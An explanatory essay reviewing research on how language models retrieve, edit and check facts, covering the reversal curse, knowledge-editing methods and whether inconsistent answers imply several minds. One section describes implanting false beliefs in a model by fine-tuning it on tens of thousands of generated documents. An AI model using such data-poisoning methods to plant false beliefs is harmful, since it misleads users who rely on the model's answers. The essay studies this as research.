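Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested the prediction about training directly. They fine-tuned two copies of a small model in two stages. In the first, one copy read 1,000 invented facts about capital cities as statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other read the same facts in five forms, such as "Name the capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies read 1,000 new facts only as statements, so any difference in how they recalled these facts had to come from the first.

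The table shows how often Pythia-410M, a model from 2023, produced the right capital. The figures are averages over 300 of the new facts and eight training runs.

| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
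| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Replacing "is" with a colon made the first copy fail almost completely. Training it four times as long on the new facts did not raise its score on the list-style request ("- Capital of X:") above zero.

The right-hand column is harder to explain with separate stores than the middle column, which on its own would fit them, since the model could have a copy of each fact that only statements reach. Neither copy of the model ever saw the new capitals in a list, so training can't have stored a special copy of them for lists. The facts used for practice didn't need to be true or about capitals. The model answered 63.9% of the list-style requests correctly after practice with the wrong capitals and 90.0% after practice with currencies.

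Jang and colleagues then took the internal state at the end of "The capital of X is" in the copy that had seen only statements, and inserted it at the end of the list-style request in the same copy. Recall rose from 0% to 96.3%. It rose almost as much when the state came from a question about a different country (95.1%) or about a currency (94.6%). These states couldn't have carried the answer. The model still had the country's name in its context, and with the right cue it could find the capital. The opposite swap, from the list-style request into the statement, reduced recall from 99.7% to 2.3%.

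This is strong evidence for shallow retrieval. If the list-style request had failed because it needed its own copy of the fact, an internal state taken from a question about another country could not have supplied it.

The cue also matters while the model is learning. In another experiment, the researchers kept the training sentences the same but shifted the model's internal state before each answer towards the state that a different request produces. After training, with the shift no longer applied, the model answered 94.3% of requests in the form "The capital of X:", compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after training with a random shift.

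The results cover models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B already answered 60.3% of the list-style requests without help. Practice also did little for "X's capital is" and "X capital:", whose endings differ from those of all the practice forms. Most importantly, every request required the model to complete a fact in the order it had learned. The study didn't test yes/no, multiple-choice or reversed questions, so the finding may not apply to them.

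### Editing a fact in one direction

Researchers have tested knowledge editing, which changes a chosen fact in a trained model, on reversed and yes/no questions. The most common methods find a layer and a word, usually the last word in the name of the fact's subject, where a small change has a large effect on the answer.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, explain the procedure with a false claim about the French actress Danielle Darrieux, that her mother language is English. Let **k** be the list of numbers that "Darrieux" sends into a layer with weights **W**. The editor first finds an output **m** that would make the model say "English". It then adds a change **Δ** to the weights so that (**W** + **Δ**)**k** is as close as possible to **m**. In the simplest case, the smallest change that does this exactly is:

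**Δ** = (**m** − **Wk**)**k**ᵀ / |**k**|²

If another question sends the numbers **k**′ into the layer, the edit changes the layer's output by:

**Δk**′ = (**m** − **Wk**) × (**k** · **k**′) / |**k**|²

The last factor measures how much the two inputs overlap. An edit therefore affects another question only to the extent that the question produces a similar cue at the edited layer. Actual methods also include terms meant to keep the change narrow by protecting unrelated facts.

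Reversing a question usually changes the cue. If an edit makes a model say that Paris is the capital of England, the edit takes effect when the model reads "Paris", but the question "What is the capital of England?" contains only "England". Xu and colleagues tested nine editing methods on edits like this one, in a study that first appeared in 2023 and now includes newer models. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, which got every reversed question "wrong" before editing because the researchers had removed any it got "right".

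| Method | Edited direction | Reversed, free text | Reversed, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| New claim and examples in the prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

Qwen 3 8B gave similar results, with 0.3% in free text and 35.7% on yes/no questions after editing with ROME.

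The free-text scores resemble the reversal curse, but these models also had an old answer that the new one had to replace. The edit about Paris doesn't remove London as the capital of England. For most methods, the probability of the new reversed answer stayed the same or fell, and the probability of the old one barely changed. The edit seems to have stored nothing that the model could use to answer the reversed question.

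The yes/no scores are higher, perhaps because the question supplies the missing cue. "Is the capital of England Paris?" mentions Paris, so a model could answer by shallow retrieval, using the edited link from Paris to England without having a link in the other direction. But "yes" was the right answer to every such question, so an edit that made the model more likely to say "yes" in general would also raise the score.

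Putting the claim in the prompt worked better than any edit but still failed on almost half of the free-text questions. GPT-3 had reversed nearly all of Berglund and colleagues' facts when they were in its prompt, but those facts were invented, so it had learned no competing answers. In most of the failures here, the model gave its original answer. For example, it still attributed "Tainted Love" to Ed Cobb when the prompt said otherwise. Putting a fact in the prompt is thus a less reliable way to correct a model that has already learned a different answer well.

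Editing a fact can also update its reverse if the model stores the relation in a suitable form. Kim, Kim and colleagues found in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) that training on a dataset of relations can produce a bilinear structure, in which one grid of numbers **R** connects two entities **a** and **b** through the product **a**ᵀ**Rb**. A question about **a** uses **a**ᵀ**R** and a question about **b** uses **Rb**, so a change to **R** affects both. In models with this structure, but not in those without it, edits carried over to the reversed fact and to other facts that depended on the edited one.

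*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an edit fitted to the cue from one side of a fact can fail when the question starts from the other side, even in masked diffusion models, which can process text in both directions. The paper distinguishes between an association that is available in the model and one that a given question can retrieve. Its solution is to install each edit from both sides.

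### Editing a fact in one format

Edits still carry over poorly when the direction stays the same and only the format changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in Qwen 2.5 7B using a method called MEMIT, then had the model judge each new claim as true or false. On one dataset, it completed 93.4% of the edited sentences with the new answer but called only 37.3% of the same claims true. On three others, it gave the new answer for 58–97% of the facts and called 14–49% of the claims true.

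Every statement in this test agreed with an edit, so the second figure is the share of statements that the model accepted. Measuring the effect of the edits would require subtracting the share it accepted before them. A low score could mean that the model still relied on the old answer for true/false questions, but 2,000 successive edits could also have damaged its ability to judge statements of any kind.

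The same study also tested prompts containing the word "not". After the edit about Darrieux, a model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On the first dataset, the edited Qwen gave the new answer to such negated prompts 72.2% of the time. This result is ambiguous because the real Darrieux's mother language is not English, so the old fact would support the same completion. The opposite test is more telling, because when the researchers edited the model with negated statements, such as "is not English", and then asked what her mother language is, it gave the negated answer 74.4% of the time.

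The formula for **Δ** suggests why. A left-to-right model processes "Danielle Darrieux" before it reaches "is" or "is not", so **k** is identical in both sentences and the edit pushes equally hard towards "English". Only the processing at later layers and words can reflect "not". Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that these edits tend to create a shortcut from a name to a word rather than new knowledge. If so, a failed transfer is better evidence about the editing method than about how the model stores facts learned in ordinary training.

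An earlier comparison supports this caution. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods for correcting facts that three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had actually got wrong. They then asked about each fact using rephrased, yes/no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. Only placing the fact in the prompt helped much across these forms. The other methods helped slightly or made the answers worse.

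One of those methods, GRACE, stores its corrections in a codebook separate from the model's weights and uses them when a question resembles the edited one. It did best on the original question for nearly every model, but on other forms of the question the models did worse than before editing. But corrections made by altering the model's own weights also carry over poorly to other formats, so we can't tell from this pattern of answers whether a model has a separate store.

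Some edits look successful only because of how they are scored. Many studies use teacher forcing, in which the program feeds the model the first tokens of the right answer and checks whether it predicts the next. If the right answer is "Jakub Pachocki", OpenAI's chief scientist, a model could pass by predicting "Pachocki" after "Jakub", even if it would have started its own answer with "Ilya". *EtCon* (2025) notes that edits can pass this test and then fail when the model writes freely. Adding a round of reinforcement learning after the edit greatly improved the written answers, but the same training did little for unedited models, so the edit must have left something in the weights that the model was not yet using.

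Open-ended answers can also reveal conflicts that don't show up in short ones. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes a failure it calls "epistemic dissonance", in which an edited model asserts the new fact, then explicitly denies it in the same reply and never returns to it.

### Facts taught through many documents

A model learns most real facts from many texts, and teaching it a new claim the same way works far better than a narrow edit. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false claims, one at a time, by fine-tuning it on 40,000 generated documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The generated documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all set in a world where the claim was true. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

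They then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without asking about it directly. It had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. For most of the 24 claims, the model usually acted as if the claim were true. It generally stuck to the claim when told that its training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. Letting Qwen 3 32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The model that graded the answers skipped the ambiguous ones, so the scores may make the beliefs look more definite than they were.

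Code for an oven looks nothing like a textbook, and training is unlikely to have created a separate copy of the claim for every such task. These results fit a single store that the model can reach in many ways. Slocum and colleagues found that using varied documents was a major reason for the spread, which agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding about practising several forms of request.

The results were different for their least plausible claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The access table would have a different law of gravity in each row. This is probably the best example of in-between belief in the editing literature, and it fails Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition if we apply that condition across tasks. We can explain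 it without two copies of one fact, though, because the model had learned the real law in its original training and the false one afterwards, and different tasks seem to bring out different laws.

The researchers also used probes to look for a difference inside the models. Ordinary probes, trained to tell true statements from false ones, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Stricter probes, trained to pick out the implanted falsehoods, detected all but the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that these probes may be detecting traces of the unusual training documents rather than disbelief in the claims.

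### Different failures, different verdicts

The **reversal curse** looks most like a directory sorted by name. An ordinary left-to-right model that learned "A is B" has one record, with a link from A to B and little or no link back. It may still be able to use that record when its own reasoning or a multiple-choice question supplies candidate answers. In the failures that Jang and colleagues repaired, by contrast, the link existed and only the cue was wrong. Models trained in both directions may have two records, as Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect, while a bilinear structure needs only one. The number of records therefore depends on the training.

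Arithmetic checking doesn't fit either kind of store. A model has no stored belief about how many apples Jane has before it reads the problem, so it must work out the answer each time. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the right sum in its upper layers, too late for the lower layers that compared the digits to use it. The third explanation comes closest, though the procedure is stable and the model fails predictably.

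For rating formats, Feldhus and colleagues' transfers support the view that Qwen 2.5 7B forms one judgement and expresses it in two ways, but the transfers mostly failed in the other four models, so the question remains open for those. Some of the conflicts may also be artefacts, since a middling rating can be compatible with a "No". A conflict is clearly an artefact when first-token scoring records a different choice from the one the model writes.

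Separate stores remain most plausible for producing a fact and checking it. A model that accepts both an old and an updated answer holds two records, but they are records of different claims. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* provides stronger evidence, finding that the same fact depends on different parameters under different tasks. But a model also uses parameters to retrieve a fact, and removing those would prevent the answer just as removing the fact would. Inserting a cue from another fact, as Jang and colleagues did, could distinguish between these explanations. For example, suppose a model has learned a claim about France only as a statement. If inserting a state from a successful true/false question about Spain allowed the model to judge that claim, the two tasks would be using the same record. None of these studies ran this test.

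## Could these inconsistencies show that there is more than one mind in the model?

Suppose an experiment did find that a model keeps one record of a fact for producing it and another for checking it. Someone might then argue that the model contains more than one mind:

1. If a single mind knows something, it can use that knowledge in all its activities at once.
2. A language model can use some of what it knows only when a question comes in a particular format.
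3. So the knowledge behind the different formats doesn't belong to a single mind.

Even if this is right, it doesn't show that there are several minds, because a system that isn't a single mind may have no mind at all. We can assess the argument without assuming that language models are conscious, by asking whether inconsistent answers would be evidence of several minds in a system that could have them.

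### Unity of access and unity of experience

Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, distinguish two kinds of unity:

- **Unity of access:** a person can report two contents together, reason from both and use both to guide action. Someone who sees a book while feeling a pain can mention both, and can look in the book for a remedy.
- **Unity of experience:** there is something it is like to see the book while feeling the pain, over and above what each is like separately.

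Unity of access can fail in healthy people. In a 1960 experiment that Bayne and Chalmers describe, George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second. He then played a tone to indicate which row to report. They correctly named 3.3 of the four letters on average, whichever row it was, so most of the 12 letters must have been available when the tone sounded. But people who had to report the whole grid named only 4.5 letters, so they had access to any one row but not to all three together.

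They could have seen the whole grid but been able to report only part of it at a time, because a report can carry only so much information at once. The result therefore doesn't suggest that their experience was divided into three. Bayne and Chalmers conclude that a failure of access doesn't entail that experience is disunified, which would need separate evidence.

The argument's first premise is therefore false of people, who often can't use everything they know for every purpose. Jack is another example, because he could recall his neighbour's apartment when given her name but couldn't recall her name when given the apartment.

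A contradiction is also different from a failure of access. Someone may realise that they have believed both that a meeting is on Tuesday and that it is on Wednesday. They noticed the conflict because they had access to both beliefs. Conflicting answers from a model would show a failure of access only if the model couldn't consider the two together.

### Split-brain patients

The best-known human precedent comes from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When such a patient sees a picture of a cat on the left and a dog on the right, the patient reports only a dog, because the half of the brain that controls speech receives the right side of the scene. But the left hand may write "CAT" while the right hand writes "DOG", and sometimes one hand scratches out what the other has written.

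Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, argued that split-brain patients are hard to reconcile with the idea of a single subject. According to *Implications of the Split Brain* (2010), he rejected several explanations that assume a unified mind and concluded that we cannot always count minds. Other philosophers count either two subjects or one subject with two streams of consciousness. Bayne and Chalmers think that a patient may have a single experience that includes both pictures but be unable to report them together.

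Philosophers disagree about how many minds a split-brain patient has, even when surgeons have cut the connection between the halves of the brain and the two halves give conflicting responses at the same time. Conflicting answers from a language model are weaker evidence of more than one mind, because they usually come from separate runs and nobody has cut a connection inside the model.

### One person on two occasions

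Most tests of producing and checking answers, including those by Mancoridis and Hitzig and those in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use two separate conversations. The second conversation includes the text of the first answer but none of the internal activity that produced it. This is like questioning one person twice, when the person has forgotten the first time. Such a test doesn't show what the model can do with both pieces of information at once.

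When its outputs are sampled, a model can contradict itself even if it receives the same prompt twice. If contradictory answers in separate conversations were enough to show that a model has two minds, asking it the same question twice could show that too.

Some philosophers think separate conversations would involve separate minds. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask in *Where is the Mind?* which entity would be the mind if a language model had one. Candidates include the model itself, the hardware that runs it and the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. They consider the virtual instance one of the three strongest candidates. The other two depend on the persona a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant.

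They favour the virtual instance over the model and the hardware because attention carries a large amount of information through a conversation. In Llama 3 70B, for example, the prediction at the 101st token can use 64,000 links to earlier text (8 attention heads per layer × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). These links don't connect one conversation to another.

On this view, a generator query and a validator query in separate conversations would reach two different minds, if they reached any, whether or not the answers agreed. The number of minds would depend on the number of conversations, so a contradiction between the answers would add no evidence of more than one mind.

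What a model has already written can also explain why its answers conflict between conversations. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It wrongly said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, but in a new session it recognised that 13 is not a factor. Across three kinds of problem, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims of this kind when shown them in a new session, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. The models had usually begun their original answers with "yes" or "no" and then written a justification.

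### A mind for every format

If we posit a separate mind for each question format that gives a different answer, the number of minds grows very quickly. In the experiment by Jang, Kim and Lee, a small model almost always named the right capital after "The capital of X is" but rarely did after "The capital of X:". On this view, one mind would know the capital, and another, which answers only when there is a colon, would not. Practising the colon format on other facts would then have to merge the two minds.

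Prompts differ in many other ways, including language, direction and whether they ask for JSON. Ten such features with two settings each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible formats. Models also succeed in some formats only part of the time, so it would be unclear whether the minds behind those formats know the fact.

A defender of the argument could set a stricter standard for what counts as a mind. Beckmann and Butlin describe one from Goldstein and Lederman, who look for entities whose behaviour can be predicted from a fairly simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. To meet this standard, a yes/no format would need something like aims of its own, as well as access to different facts. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, suggests that one model might support many agents, depending on the context and prompt. A persona with its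 own values is a better candidate for such an agent than a multiple-choice format.

A single memory with unreliable retrieval would produce the same contradictions, and it would also explain why Jang and colleagues could restore an answer by supplying a better cue. Pres and colleagues trace many inconsistencies to the more general practice of specifying and testing a model's behaviour one output at a time. Training of this kind does little to make a model's answers to different questions agree. These explanations don't rule out a second mind, but assuming one wouldn't explain anything more.

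### If rational unity makes one agent

The argument is stronger if the effort to be consistent is what makes someone a single agent. In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane (1997) defines a person by a commitment to overall rational unity, which means bringing one's beliefs and aims into a single point of view. On this account, several human beings could form one person, or one human being could contain several persons.

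On Rovane's view, persistent contradiction counts directly against unity. Ordinary people contradict themselves too, but someone who notices that they have two dates for one meeting will usually try to find out which is right. A system that was aware of both dates and kept using one for writing and the other for checking, without treating this as a problem, would not be doing what Rovane thinks a single agent must do, whether it stored the date once or twice.

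However, inconsistency alone doesn't show that a model contains two agents of this kind. The part that produces answers and the part that checks them would each have to maintain a consistent point of view. There is little evidence that they do. Models also contradict themselves within one format when only the wording changes, which suggests that they lack the consistency of even one agent.

The standard may also not apply to every model. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. If a model isn't subject to these norms, there is no agent for its contradictions to divide.

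### Asking both questions in one conversation

A stronger test would put both questions in one context and make the conflict visible. It could work as follows:

1. The model answers a question in free text.
2. In the same conversation, it judges a statement of that answer as true or false.
3. If the two replies conflict, the researchers quote both and ask the model whether they can both be right, and if not, which one it stands by.
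4. Later in the conversation, they ask for the fact again in each format to see whether the correction lasts.

The prompt in step 3 must not suggest which answer is right, because models tend to adopt whatever answer a user supplies. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined 81 wrong answers that Qwen 2.5 7B had kept when first asked to answer again. Asking further times corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording, but in other trials supplying a plausible wrong answer also made the model abandon many right answers. A model that changes its answer may therefore just be copying the answer it was given, so the researchers would have to quote the two replies in both orders.

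No one appears to have published the full test. Studies that cover parts of it show that a model often doesn't resolve a conflict between its answers even when both are in the same context.

The closest study is Yang and Jia's *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025). They collected wrong answers that each model contradicted in its own replies to separate questions. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. The researchers then inserted the wrong answer into the model's reply and let the model continue. The table shows how often it retracted the answer.

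| | Person who meets two conditions | Child of a given parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The models usually did not retract the error. But the conflicting fact, such as Clinton's birthplace, was not in the context, so the models had to recall it unprompted. Yang and Jia also used a probe to measure what they call the model's momentary belief. The probe often classified a wrong answer as true at the moment the model gave it, and the models tended to retract only answers that the probe classified as false. When the researchers shifted the models' internal state towards "false", the models retracted over 70% of their answers, including right ones. This looks like one changeable state rather than two minds that disagree at the same time. The study left out models trained to reason at length, which retract answers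 much more often.

In other studies, the conflicting answers appeared in the same reply. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) describes replies in which a model states an answer, works out a different one in its explanation and usually doesn't mention the difference. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new information that weakened an earlier conclusion, then asked in a single turn what effect it had and whether the conclusion still followed. GPT-5-mini identified the weakening 95.4% of the time but correctly judged whether the conclusion still followed only 20.3% of the time, so in at least 75% of cases it got the first question right and the second wrong. Some of these pairs of answers may not be strict contradictions, since a weakened conclusion can still be likely.

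A shared context can even make errors harder to correct. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions about videos, giving them the clues either all at once or one per turn. On average, the models kept 97.0% of their single-paragraph accuracy when the clues came as a list in one message, but only 75.2% when the clues came one per turn. In tests on six models, planting a wrong guess in a model's earlier replies lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 28.9 percentage points, while deleting those replies raised it by 2.4 to 12.1 points.

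A model's failure to resolve a conflict doesn't show that its access is divided. Bayne and Chalmers define access by what a subject could report and use, not by what it does report. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave GPT-5 mini a tax problem that said a couple filed jointly in 2017 and also that they filed separately. The model calculated the tax as if there were no conflict, but when asked to check the same text, it quoted both statements and pointed out the contradiction. Both facts were available to the model together, but solving the problem didn't prompt it to compare them.

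Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar pattern by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Tsui measures the difference as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after an error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. In Tsui's tests of 14 open models, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced it by 89.3% on average, with no further training. Tsui had inserted most of these errors. When models were shown errors they had made themselves, now presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them, so models may make many of their natural errors because they don't know the right answer.

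If one word can get a model to use what it knows, the problem looks more like a habit of continuing what it started than a barrier between two minds. A barrier would be more likely if a model could report each answer but couldn't compare them, even when it saw both and had room to reason. The closest known case is Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which computed sums too late to check them, but a model can get around that barrier by writing the sum down.
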